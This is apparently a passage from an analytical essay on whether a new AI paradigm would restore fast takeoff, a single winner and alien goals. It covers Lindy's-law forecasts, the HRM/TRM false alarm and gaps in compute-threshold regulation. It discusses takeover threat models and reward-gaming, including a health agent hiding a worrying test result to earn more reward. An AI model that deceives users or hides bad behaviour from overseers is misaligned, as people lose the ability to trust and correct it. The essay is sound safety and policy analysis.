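LeCun's account of the incidents fits Byrnes's argument, perhaps better than LeCun intended. Byrnes expects a planner to do whatever its objective requires, including exploiting any gap in its constraints. LeCun also points to the limits of present AI, but this is a weak defence of his own project, which aims to build something more intelligent. His best argument is that progress will be gradual. Aircraft engineers can study a crash and change the next design, and AI developers could do the same as long as early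 failures stay small and people can still switch the system off. If a new method went from useful to superhuman within months, as Byrnes expects, developers might have few failures to learn from.

Other critics of language models are more worried. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that AI poses many real risks but dismisses the idea that it will end humanity by 2030.

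Silver and Sutton suggest in a 2025 paper that users could correct an agent's goals. If an agent were making too many paperclips, people's concern could change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. Companies similarly revise bonus schemes that staff have learned to game. Byrnes counts this proposal among those with an unsolved alignment problem. He argues that a reward based on human judgement cannot distinguish an agent that does nothing bad from one whose bad behaviour goes unnoticed. For example, a health agent that earns more when its user is content can improve the user's sleep, but it can also hide a worrying test result. Correction works as long as users can discover what the agent tries to hide, so it is a sensible plan for early systems but a poor one for a superintelligence.

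Sutton is also less troubled by AI with aims of its own. He told Patel in 2025 that he thinks digital intelligence or augmented humans will inevitably succeed people, and that people could choose to see these successors as their offspring. He and Byrnes disagree about what would be a bad outcome, and evidence about reward functions can't settle that disagreement.

Sutskever hopes to build AI that cares about sentient life in general. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he said this might be easier than making AI care about people alone, because the AI would be sentient too. He suggested that empathy emerges because the brain models other minds with the same circuits it uses to model itself, which is efficient. Byrnes rejects the claim that empathy follows from this kind of modeling. A soldier can predict an enemy's fear by imagining his own and then use the prediction to win. Byrnes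 says that people assume empathy is the default because their own social instincts are so strong.

Patel raised a different problem. If most sentient beings are eventually AIs, an AI that cares about all sentient beings equally might give humans only a very small share of its concern. Sutskever accepted that his criterion might not be the best. An AI with equal concern for all sentient beings would not have alien goals in the strict sense, since it would give human welfare some weight, but people could still lose most of what they have.

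### Copying human social instincts

Byrnes agrees that a brain-like system could care about people, since most people do. He spends much of his time trying to find out how the brain produces this concern. He thinks the brain's reward signals come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem. He estimates that the genetic instructions for compassion and respect for norms are equivalent to dozens to hundreds of lines of code. Programmers could write that much code by hand if they knew what it should do.

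The puzzle is how genes can refer to something like a friend's sadness. To create a sweet tooth, they only have to connect taste receptors on the tongue to a reward. But no sense organ detects a friend's sadness, and the cortex learns the concepts of that friend and of sadness after birth. Sutskever told Patel that he also finds it mysterious how evolution gave people desires about abstract things like their social standing.

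Byrnes has proposed a partial answer, in which the older parts of the brain learn which patterns of activity in the cortex go with a person's own distress. Thinking about Alice's distress produces some of the same patterns, which set off a faint version of the same reaction. If another circuit signals at that moment that the thought is about a person, the brain can attach a reward or a penalty to the combination. A reward instead of a penalty would make people enjoy an enemy's pain. Byrnes therefore differs from Sutskever in holding that the overlap between the patterns does not produce kindness by itself.

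Byrnes calls this kind of reward "non-behaviourist" because it depends on what the system is thinking as well as on what it does. It could help prevent deception, because a reward based only on outward behaviour cannot penalise a secret plan that the system has not yet acted on. Compassion might not be enough, since the drugged patients in the care home do feel good, so Byrnes also studies the drive to have other people's approval. In humans this drive works even when nobody is watching, and many people would feel ashamed just imagining the drip.

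So far this is a theory about the brain, not a tested method for AI. Even a perfect copy of human instincts would not guarantee good behaviour, because people who have them also start wars and usually feel less compassion for strangers than for friends. An AI with those instincts would still be much better than one that gives no weight to people's interests.

Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because such a remedy may be possible. Yudkowsky often compares AI training to evolution, which selected people's drives without controlling the goals those drives would lead to. Byrnes expects programmers to write the drives themselves, which removes one step at which things can go wrong. He also thinks a superintelligence could care about how it acts as well as about results, like a person who sincerely wants to be a good friend. And its goals might not have to be exactly right. It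 could, for example, set up a long period in which people decide what future they want, and then respect their decision.

### Which changes would keep the human influence

An AI built with a new method would still have goals influenced by humans if human text shaped what it does, and not only what it knows. More reinforcement learning on today's models would gradually weaken that influence, and developers could watch for this from one model to the next.

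A language model that updated its own weights would also start with human habits. Over time, its behaviour would depend more on how it chose which lessons to keep. Byrnes argues that the models in his sealed data centre could keep making progress only by selecting ideas that helped them achieve their goals, and that this selection would eventually outweigh everything they had learned from text. He therefore expects a language model that reached superintelligence to become ruthless too.

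A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* replied that people also pursued goals for thousands of years and invented science along the way, but their social instincts kept most of them from becoming ruthless. A model that had absorbed those instincts from text might use them when deciding what to learn. Byrnes repeated his point that a language model cannot imitate the process of learning, but this does not show that a model would lose the decency it had copied from people if some other mechanism did the learning. The commenter was defending the optimists for the sake of argument, and personally thought developers would probably make such a system ruthless by accident. Of the possible hybrids, one whose copied instincts guide its learning gives human goals the best chance of surviving, though nobody knows how long they would last.

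Another hybrid would let a language model propose plans and a separate planner choose among them. Picking the best of n proposals adds at most log₂ n bits of selection, or about 3 bits for ten proposals and 20 for a million. The best of ten is still something a person might well have suggested, but with a million proposals there is a real chance that the planner will choose a very strange one. Developers could keep the plans closer to what people would suggest by limiting the search, but the system would be somewhat less capable. Byrnes says this would not work for a brain-like AGI, which has no human habits to fall back on and needs strong reinforcement learning to do anything useful.

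A designer could also give the system the goal of fulfilling people's wishes, which it would infer from what they say and do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long favoured this approach, because a system that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask and to accept correction. It could work without a language model. But someone would still have to specify how the system should infer wishes from behaviour, and a poor specification could lead it to treat a drugged patient's request for another dose as good evidence of what the patient wants.

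LeCun's full architecture and Sutton's OaK would remove the human influence unless their builders restored it. Such systems might watch human video for years and later read every book, but this would only help them predict people. Byrnes doesn't think a good upbringing would make up for the missing drives either, since a sociopath who is treated kindly may return the kindness only as long as doing so benefits them.

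A system can contain a language model and still have goals that human text played no part in shaping. This would happen if a planner with its own reward used the model only to predict how people would react to its plans. The model would also make the system much better at persuading and deceiving people.

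## How much of the old expectation would return

The old takeover scenario requires speed, a single winner and alien goals together. The chance of all three depends first on whether a new kind of AI arrives at all, and then on whether it arrives before language models reach superintelligence on their own, because after that it would hardly matter.

### When a new kind of AI might arrive

Alexander gives a simple forecast in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He arranges the inventions behind today's models in a family tree and asks how far back a sceptic would go to find the wrong turn. LeCun would go back to the transformer, which was nine years old when Alexander wrote. Someone who blamed deep learning itself would go back to about 2010, or 16 years. Alexander then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it has lasted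 so far. If a field has gone a years since its last comparable advance, the chance of waiting more than t further years is

P(wait > t) = a/(a + t)

With a = 9, the chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, so there is a 25 per cent chance of an advance within three years and a 50 per cent chance within nine. With a = 16, the chance reaches 25 per cent after a little over five years. Alexander concludes that people who think AI needs a new paradigm should still take seriously the chance of getting one by about 2030.

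Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains the rule with the example of a geyser. A visitor who knows only that the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago shouldn't expect an eruption in the next hour, but if all they know is that it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows one way to derive the formula. Suppose advances come at a constant rate of k a year, but nobody knows k, and every value between 0 and some high limit K is equally likely. For a given k, the chance of no advance in t years is e^(−kt). The average over all values of k is

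S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt) ≈ 1/(Kt)

Dividing S(a + t) by S(a) gives a/(a + t). The derivation assumes the field doesn't change, so each year without an advance only adds evidence that k is low.

The physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that people should use the rule only when they can't identify any relevant time scale. In 1999 he found six dogs more than ten years old. The rule gave each an even chance of living to twice its age, so Caves offered the rule's best-known advocate, the astrophysicist Richard Gott, a $1,000 bet on each dog at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and all six dogs died too early for him to have won. AI research also has time scales, such as how long it takes to train a model, build a data centre or educate a researcher, but none of them limits the date of a discovery as firmly as ageing limits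 a dog's lifespan.

The answer also depends on which past advance we count from. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the multilayer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and models that reason step by step in 2024. Counting from 2024 gives a 25 per cent chance of another advance within eight months, while counting from 1967 gives the same chance within 20 years.

Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the rule predicts because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. Ord shows that if the rate of advances rises in proportion to the time since the last one, the chance of waiting more than t years becomes (a/(a + t))². With a = 9, the chance of an advance within three years rises from 25 to 44 per cent. If the rate grows exponentially, the Lindy effect disappears, and a long wait so far is no reason to expect another long one.

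But an advance as important as the transformer might not supply what language models lack. If the next such advance has a 50 per cent chance of doing so, the 25 per cent falls to about 13 per cent. Alexander uses the same rule to predict that the current trend in AI will last roughly another seven years. That is consistent with a new paradigm arriving early only if the new paradigm continues the trend, which Alexander expects and Byrnes does not.

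Byrnes's forecast in *Foom & Doom 1* is "probably 5 to 25 years", which meant 2030 to 2050 when he gave it. To people who find that too soon, he points out that the field went from having no large language models in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that deep learning was a backwater until 2012. He doubts that anyone will succeed in under five years, given where he thinks the research stands, but 2050 is close enough that he doesn't rule out its taking that long. With a = 9, Lindy's law gives a 36 per cent chance of an advance within five years, 38 per cent between 5 and 25 years, and 26 per cent later still. Byrnes therefore gives the middle range a higher probability than Lindy's law does, though he admits that he doesn't know.

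### Other forecasts

Most published forecasts concern powerful AI of any kind, so we can learn little from them about a change of paradigm. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science, but he couldn't rule out that it would arrive within nine months. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed people is a reason to spread one's probability over many years.

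Greenblatt comes closer to the question in his 2025 comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He put the chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress at about 10 per cent before AI can fully automate AI research, and at about 20 per cent at any point before extreme superintelligence. He gave a 65 per cent chance that language models would be the main route to AI that automates its own research, if such AI arrives before 2035. For superintelligence, he gave language models only about a 30 per cent chance and said he was even more confused about that number.

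In another exchange under the essay, one commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years if language models disappoint. The commenter argued that neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's algorithm without finding it, and that some intelligent behaviour from language models doesn't mean success is one insight away. The other replied that researchers can now run many experiments on the scale of a human lifetime of learning, and gave a 20 per cent chance of human-level AI within ten years even if progress fizzles. Both have a point, because cheap computing makes it easier to test ideas but researchers still have to think of the right one.

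Surveys are often cited as evidence that a shift is coming. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* describes a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level AI. The question was about scaling, so a researcher who expected one more training stage to be enough could give the same answer as Byrnes. The survey also came before most of the mathematical results of 2026. A commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* warns that AI survey results depend heavily on how the questions are designed.

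In the same survey, more than 60 per cent of respondents thought that human-like reasoning would need a large symbolic part, meaning explicit rules or programs, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Chollet's combination of a neural network with program search fits that description, and developers could build it around a language model. The result therefore gives some support to the idea that a shift would lead to hybrids.

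The probability that a shift comes first depends as much on how soon language models would reach superintelligence as on these forecasts. If they would take t years, Lindy's law gives a chance of t/(9 + t) that an advance comparable to the transformer comes before then, which is 25 per cent for t = 3 and 53 per cent for t = 10. Faster progress in language models therefore leaves less time for a replacement, unless the models speed up the search for one.

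### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose the chance of a shift is 0.3, which is what Lindy's law gives for a deadline a little under four years away. Suppose also that a fast takeoff, a single winner and alien goals each have a probability of 0.6 with a shift and 0.2 without one. The probabilities without a shift are above zero because language models could speed up AI research, one company could pull ahead, and enough reinforcement learning could weaken what the models learned from people. Within each case, the three are assumed for now to be independent.

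The chance that all three occur is then

0.3 × 0.6³ + 0.7 × 0.2³ = 0.0648 + 0.0056 = 0.0704

or about 7 per cent. The shift accounts for 0.0648 of that, or 92 per cent, although it happens less than a third of the time.

The common shortcut of multiplying the three features' overall probabilities understates the chance of the full old scenario. Each feature has an overall probability of 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the shortcut gives 0.32³, or about 0.033, which is less than half the correct figure. The result is too low because the three features share a cause. If a fast takeoff happens, a shift has probably taken place, which makes the other two features more likely.

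The full scenario is still much less likely than the appearance of at least one of its three features, which has a 62 per cent chance in this example. Even after a shift, the most likely outcome is exactly two features, at 43 per cent, while all three appear 22 per cent of the time. Two features would appear, for example, in a fast takeoff with one winner whose AI has fairly human goals, or in a fast takeoff where several companies' AIs have alien goals.

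Now suppose that two thirds of shifts are hybrids, and that a hybrid gives each feature a probability of only 0.3. The other third replace language models entirely and keep the 0.6. The chance of all three becomes

0.1 × 0.6³ + 0.2 × 0.3³ + 0.7 × 0.2³ = 0.0216 + 0.0054 + 0.0056 = 0.0326

The total falls by more than half, to about 3.3 per cent, even though the chance of a shift is unchanged. (The shortcut gave nearly the same number by coincidence.) If every shift were still a full replacement, the chance of a shift would have to fall from 30 to 12 per cent to produce the same reduction.

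The kind of shift therefore matters as much as whether one comes. If a hybrid were certain, the chance of all three features would be 2.7 per cent, which is lower than the 7 per cent from a 30 per cent chance of full replacement. We can't tell which of these situations we are in from an argument that language models will hit a wall.

The result is also very sensitive to the guesses, because the calculation multiplies three of them. In the version without hybrids, changing 0.6 to 0.5 lowers the total to 4.3 per cent and changing it to 0.7 raises the total to 10.8 per cent, yet nobody knows these probabilities to within 0.1.

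People also disagree about whether evidence from language models should change the estimates for a different kind of AI. Greenblatt treats the enormous investment in AI as roughly two-to-one evidence for a slower takeoff, because only people who expected a slow takeoff predicted it. Evidence of that strength would lower the probability of a fast takeoff from 0.6 (odds of 3 to 2) to 0.43 (3 to 4), and the overall probability from 7 to about 5 per cent. Byrnes could answer that investment in language models is weak evidence about a method that needs hardly any money. Greenblatt thinks we can learn something from language models about how fast later paradigms will progress. His view is reasonable for a hybrid, but much harder to defend for a system that learns in a completely different way.

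### How the three features affect one another

Treating a fast takeoff and a single winner as independent is convenient but wrong. If training needs little compute, a fast takeoff is more likely because nobody has to wait for new data centres, but more groups can also build the system. Suppose that training after a shift is equally likely to need a little compute or a lot. If it needs a little, the probability of a fast takeoff is 0.8 and that of a single winner is 0.4. If it needs a lot, the two numbers are swapped. Each probability still averages 0.6, but the chance of both is 0.32 instead of 0.36. In the version without hybrids, this lowers the total from 7.0 to 6.3 per cent.

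Speed has the opposite effect, because a fast takeoff can turn a short lead into a decisive one. Suppose the probability of a single winner is 0.8 if takeoff is fast and 0.3 if it is slow. The average is again 0.6, but the probability of a fast takeoff with a single winner is now 0.48, which raises the total to 9.2 per cent.

The second effect is probably stronger if takeoff lasts only weeks, because cheap training produces many competitors only after the method has spread.

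A single winner might also make alien goals less likely, since a group that is far ahead can use some of its lead to test and correct its system. But a group that doesn't know how close its rivals are may be afraid to pause for this, and extra time helps only if its researchers know what to fix.

Takeoff speed and alien goals are linked because imitating people affects both. A system that imitates human work can be useful early, which smooths the takeoff, and it also picks up human habits. A system that learns without imitation lacks both advantages. Separating hybrids from full replacements captures part of this link, but hybrids would differ in how many human habits they keep.

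### Three sizes of change

The table gives the most likely direction of each effect compared with today's language models.

| Change | Speed | Concentration | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training stage on the same models | Little change, because progress still depends on large training runs | Little change, because the same companies have the models and the data centres | Somewhat less human if the new stage relies on rewards |
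| Hybrid | Uncertain: weak versions would improve in public, but one that worked at once would start from a high level | Somewhat higher if the method stays secret, though rivals have similar models to add it to | Depends on whether habits learned from people guide further learning |
| Full replacement | Probably faster if it needs little hardware, because the old limits on scaling no longer apply | Higher at first if a small group can finish unnoticed, but lower once others can copy it cheaply | Alien unless the builders find a way to make the system care about people |

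Byrnes's view belongs in the bottom row for all three features. He doubts that a hybrid could reach superintelligence, but expects that one that did would become ruthless.

Greenblatt expects developers to combine a new method with language models if they can, so his forecast of speed fits the middle row best. He thinks takeoff will most likely last six months to a few years, depending on what one counts, with some chance of about a decade. He gives 3 per cent to a very small team, so he doesn't rule out the bottom row.

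One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects memory and continual learning to work badly at first and improve gradually, but still expects a jump in usefulness once they are good enough. This mix of gradual progress and a sudden jump is plausible. A company might watch its system improve smoothly for a year and then find within a month that it can do whole jobs alone.

Alexander predicts that progress would continue at the old rate under a new paradigm, whether it replaces language models or is a smaller change, but his forecast covers only speed. LeCun wants to replace language models but expects gradual progress and goals that engineers can control, so he disagrees with Byrnes about two of the three cells in the bottom row. Sutskever hasn't described his method in enough detail to place it in any row.

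## What warning signs would show the shift

Byrnes expects very little warning. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects that shortly before superintelligence, the decisive method will look much like probabilistic programming does today, a branch of AI with some enthusiastic supporters but little wider attention. An early version might make money in robotics without changing anyone's mind about it. Since he expects no release before superintelligence, outsiders would probably have no general product to judge.

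Seth Herd, who worked for years in a lab that modelled the cortex, hopes that new systems will learn badly before they learn well. He argues that most people take a danger seriously only when they can see it, so watching a clumsy machine improve might alarm them in time. Byrnes replies that researchers have worked on the brain's algorithm for decades and already have clumsy versions, but these toy models don't alarm anyone.

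Both therefore expect weak versions of the new system but disagree about whether anyone will notice them. The most useful warning signs are those outsiders could measure while the system is still worse than a language model at nearly everything.

### Signs in the technology

The most direct sign would be a system that had never trained on human text but learned new skills with about as little practice as a person needs. Testers could count the hours or examples it takes to reach a fixed level in several unrelated tasks, such as playing an unfamiliar video game, controlling a robot arm and using a small invented language. In a real shift, one system would learn all three without its builders redesigning it for each one. Systems made for a single test can cause false alarms, because builders can put knowledge of the task into the design or turn a thousand examples into a million by rotating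 and recolouring them. If Greenblatt is right that early versions will be inefficient, toy systems might show this sign years ahead. If Byrnes is right, a system that passed the test might be only weeks from superintelligence.

A new method could also reveal itself by improving faster than language models as computing power grows, even if it starts out worse. Suppose that the part of the error that training can remove falls as C^(−0.05) for language models, where C is the computation, and as C^(−0.10) for the new method. In a small experiment, the new method makes 1.5 times as much error. The ratio between the two shrinks as C^(−0.05), so the new method catches up when the computation has grown by a factor of

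1.5^(1/0.05) = 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300

To see the shift coming, researchers would have to train the new kind of system and a language model at five or six sizes each, on the same data, and compare how quickly they improve with size. Even then, rapid improvement can slow at larger sizes, and a poorly tuned language model would make the new system look better than it is. The warning could also be short. If the small experiment took one chip one day, the run needed to catch up with language models would take 100 chips about a month.

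Lasting learning takes longer to test. Testers would let a system learn a skill on the job, delete its notes and conversation history, and check weeks later what it could still do and whether it learned the next skill faster. After a shift, a system would keep improving for months and build on earlier lessons, as a human worker does. Better note-keeping can produce a similar pattern, and so can a company quietly retraining its model on users' conversations. If this sign appeared in a hybrid on sale to the public, many customers would watch the system improve, and that might give a year or more of notice, which is roughly what Herd hopes for.

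### Signs in laboratories and markets

A strong result from a small group with few chips is the sign that best matches Byrnes's scenario. The figure to watch is the cost of training a system to a given level on general tests, with outsiders confirming that level on problems the group has not seen. Small groups often get good results on narrow problems, so false alarms are common. A published result also gives other researchers time to react, perhaps months if the method still needs work. But a group close to a decisive result has reasons not to publish. A commenter on the summer 2025 post *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* argued that the inventors of one new design probably would have kept quiet if they had seen a way to match GPT-4 within six months.

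Silence can therefore be a sign too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. In AI, one could look for a group of researchers who all stop publishing soon after an encouraging result. But researchers also go quiet because they have joined a company or their idea failed. SSI's secrecy is equally consistent with a breakthrough and a disappointment. Silence might begin a year or two before a system is finished, but observers could not tell from it how far the work has got.

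Large chip purchases by laboratories outside the language-model race are relatively easy to see, because analysts can follow orders, cloud contracts and new power connections. The warning sign would be a laboratory with no product moving from small experiments to tens of thousands of chips. SSI's deal with Nvidia comes close to this. A purchase alone proves little, since investors also fund chips in the hope of a result, and some laboratories need them to train video models. It might give several months' notice, because the buyer has to install the chips and complete a training run. However, this sign won't appear if ten chips are enough to build the new kind of AI.

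### The false alarm of 2025

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a small company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It had 27 million parameters, whereas leading language models have trillions, and it learned from about 1,000 puzzles and no ordinary text. Sapient reported that HRM solved 41 per cent of ARC-AGI-1, the first version of Chollet's puzzles, more than some well-known language models. Social media posts about it drew over 4 million views.

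HRM's design is loosely based on the brain. One small network works quickly on details, and another updates the overall plan more slowly. After each round, the model produces an answer, then either stops or feeds its work back in for another round.

HRM seemed to show several signs of a new paradigm at once: little data, few chips, a small company and a design based on the brain. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* gave a probability of about 75 per cent that this line of research would match GPT-4's language ability by 1 February 2026 with at most a tenth of its parameters. A prediction market on a similar question stood at 12 per cent and later at 9. Sceptics replied that nobody had shown HRM doing language, mathematics or programming. One pointed out that AlphaZero's network for Go had perhaps 23 million parameters, so a small network that did one thing well was not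 new.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* then tested the model on hidden puzzles. The model solved 32 per cent of those in the first version of the benchmark and 2 per cent in the harder second version. The first score was lower than the published one but still impressive for the model's size. The team wrote that this score might have fallen to 10 per cent or less if Sapient had simply fitted the model to the public puzzles.

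The team next changed one part at a time to find out what produced the result. An ordinary transformer of the same size scored within about 5 points of the brain-inspired design, so that design mattered little. Feeding the answer back in had a much larger effect: one round of refinement added 13 points, and eight rounds in total doubled the score of a model that answered immediately.

For each puzzle, HRM received only a grid and an identification number, without the example pairs that a person would study. It had learned which rule went with the number by training on that puzzle's examples, so it could not attempt a puzzle that was missing from its training. When the team trained it only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles, it still solved 31 per cent of them. This wasn't cheating, because HRM had not seen the answers it had to produce, but most of its score came from learning those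 particular puzzles rather than a skill it could apply to new ones.

The forecaster accepted that this analysis and GPT-5's strong results made the forecast less likely to come true, but remained worried about the general line of research.

That October, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, presented a simpler and better version, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It used one two-layer network instead of two larger ones. Training it for ARC took about three days on four H100s, which would cost less than $600 at $2 per chip-hour. The scores below are for the public puzzles, with two attempts at each:

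| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| o3-mini-high | not public | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not public | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 with reasoning | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

ARC Prize gave the work first place in its 2025 paper awards. But two of Jolicoeur-Martineau's results suggested that TRM was not the start of a new paradigm. TRM solved 87.4 per cent of a set of hard Sudokus with two layers but only 79.5 per cent with four, and a method that is about to become the new paradigm should improve as it grows. The version that was best at Sudoku solved none of the mazes, so the design had to change with the kind of puzzle.

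*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined a trained copy of TRM that scored 40 per cent. It scored zero when given the wrong identification numbers. About 11 of the 40 points came from running it on 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and taking a vote. It reached 94 per cent of its final accuracy after the first step, although repeated reasoning was supposed to be its strength.

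Later work tried either to improve the puzzle-solvers or to bring the idea to language. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, replaced TRM's two internal states with one and gained 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 but only 0.5 on ARC-AGI-2. They also list several studies that found HRM's hierarchy unnecessary. *Think Deep, Speak Once* (2026) notes that HRM and TRM cannot understand ordinary language, so it builds a hybrid by attaching a TRM-like block to an existing language model.

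Sapient itself trained a billion-parameter language model from scratch for $1,472, in 46 hours on 16 H100s, according to *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026). The model performed about as well as open models two to seven times its size that had used at least 96 times as much computation. This result, the most interesting of the series, came closer to the 2025 forecast than most sceptics had expected. Still, the model scored 60.7 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while GPT-4 had scored about 86 per cent in 2023. It also does not keep learning during use.

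Much of the saving also came from the training data rather than the new design. Instead of raw web text, the company used question-and-answer pairs, some written by other AI models. An ordinary transformer rose from 40.6 to 53.2 per cent on MMLU when Wang and colleagues trained it only to produce the answers and let it read each question as a whole. Switching to the HRM design added another 7.5 points. The model also needed 40 billion different tokens, about 200 times the number of words a person takes in by age 18.

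ARC Prize published its analysis about ten weeks after HRM appeared, although the main test took just over nine hours and cost less than $150. That was quick for research, but a two-month takeoff would have ended before the analysis was published.

### How much a sign should change one's mind

A sign is strong evidence only if it would be unlikely without a shift. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect:

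P(shift | sign) = P(sign | shift) × P(shift) / [P(sign | shift) × P(shift) + P(sign | no shift) × P(no shift)]

Take the sign to be that a tiny system, trained on no ordinary text, beats well-known language models on a hard puzzle test. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that there was a 2 per cent chance that a decisive shift was under way, and that such a shift would produce this sign 90 per cent of the time. Ordinary progress might produce it 60 per cent of the time, because the test offered prize money and many teams were building systems just for it. In the same year, another team trained a separate network on each puzzle, with no other data, and solved 20 to 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1. The result is

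(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.606 ≈ 0.03

The probability rises from 2 to 3 per cent. A far more informative sign would be one unchanged system learning the video game, the robot arm and the invented language from human amounts of practice. If a shift would produce that half the time and ordinary progress only 1 per cent of the time, seeing it would raise the probability from 2 to about 50 per cent. But this sign is less likely than the first to appear, even during a real shift.

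It is also easy to count the same evidence more than once. HRM's small size, small training set and low cost all follow from its being a specialised puzzle-solver, so treating them as three independent signs would exaggerate a single observation.

A lack of warning signs shouldn't be very reassuring either. If the decisive method will look like dozens of other niche topics until the last few months, the present would look about the same whether or not such a method was coming.

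### Who is watching

Governments mostly watch large training runs. If training a general-purpose model used more than 10²⁵ operations, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and applies most of its duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

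In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that the new kind of AI will need a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. His example is GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new AI would need about 2 × 10²². The table compares this figure with HRM-Text and with two of the estimates based on 20 years of brain activity.

| Training run | Operations | Compared with the EU threshold | Compared with California's threshold |
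|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text | 10²¹ | 10,000 times too small | 100,000 times too small |
| Byrnes's prediction | 2 × 10²² | 500 times too small | 5,000 times too small |
| 20 years at 10¹⁵ a second | 6 × 10²³ | 17 times too small | 170 times too small |
| 20 years at 10¹⁷ a second | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 times over | 1.7 times too small |

Ten H100s could complete the run Byrnes predicts in a little over three weeks. They would need more than 30 years to reach the EU's compute threshold and more than 300 to reach California's. Lowering the thresholds enough to cover such a run would also cover a huge number of harmless projects, since any start-up can afford a run of 10²² operations.

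The European Commission can designate a model below the EU's compute threshold as a systemic risk because of its test results or number of users, among other reasons, but only if it knows the model exists. The EU's AI Act also exempts models that developers use only for research before release, and Byrnes expects the dangerous system to be at that stage. California's law requires officials to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027, so they could propose a trigger based on ability. For now, the law's whistleblower protections don't cover people who work for a developer below its compute threshold.

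Several bills before the US Congress in 2026 would let the federal government evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, though none had become law by early December. If Congress passes a bill that defines frontier models by training computation, it will have the same gap as California's law. A definition based on ability would legally cover a small system, but officials can't evaluate a system they don't know about.

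The leading companies' own safety frameworks suit this problem better in one respect, because they depend largely on what a model can do in tests, so a small but dangerous system built inside one of those companies could trigger that company's rules. But a framework binds only the company that adopted it, and continual learning makes the tests less reliable because, as Byrnes notes, a system might fail to understand something on the day of the test and work it out later.

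Few researchers are watching for a paradigm that could replace language models. Byrnes estimates that more than 95 per cent of people in AI safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. When he opened the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, the first 20 posts all either concerned today's language models or assumed that they would keep scaling. He also thinks that many people trying to replace language models sincerely describe their work as making AI more controllable or robust, and that regulators will believe them, so a research programme of the kind he fears could look like a safety project.

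### What monitoring could add

The cheapest improvement would be a standing team that checks surprising results from small systems within days. It should test whether the trained system can handle problems that were not in its training, whether it improves when it gets bigger, and whether the same design works on unrelated tasks. These tests would have shown that HRM and TRM were specialised puzzle-solvers, and the computing would have cost a few thousand dollars at most. But the team could only test what developers gave it. ARC Prize, for example, verifies systems like HRM only if they are open source, which rules out a group that wants to stay hidden.

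Forecasts with clear conditions would also help. Commenters on the 2025 post noted that ordinary progress could fulfill a prediction about parameter counts, since much smaller language models had already caught up with the original GPT-4. One suggested tying the forecast to training computation or data instead, or requiring that the model learn mostly continuously rather than in a separate training phase. A prediction market on such a question would at least show when informed people changed their minds. But market prices don't distinguish well between small probabilities, because betting against an unlikely event ties up money for a long time to earn very little.

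Another commenter proposed estimating how much computation, memory and money a dangerous system would need, then preparing rules for the most likely cases, including chips with built-in controls. If such a system needed 1,000 data-centre chips, a government could watch large rentals and require cloud companies to identify their customers. If it needed only ten, too many ordinary customers would rent that many for a government to investigate them all. New controls would also not cover the gaming cards and data-centre chips that people already own.

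A confidential reporting channel might help detect some of the groups that the other measures miss. A researcher who saw a small system learn several unrelated skills could alert a government team without publishing the method. Legal protection could extend to employees of small laboratories. This would work only if somebody inside recognised the danger and wanted to report it, which might never happen in a loyal team of five.

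Public warnings could also help developers build the new kind of AI. One reader of the 2025 post told its author not to discuss designs that might be far more efficient than language models, because people who build AI read the same website. The author replied that everything in the post was already widely known. That was a fair defence of a post about HRM, but it would not apply to a real discovery. But keeping such a discovery secret would prevent outsiders from assessing the risk or preparing for it. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to work out safety methods and test procedures now, while the new kind of AI still seems irrelevant.
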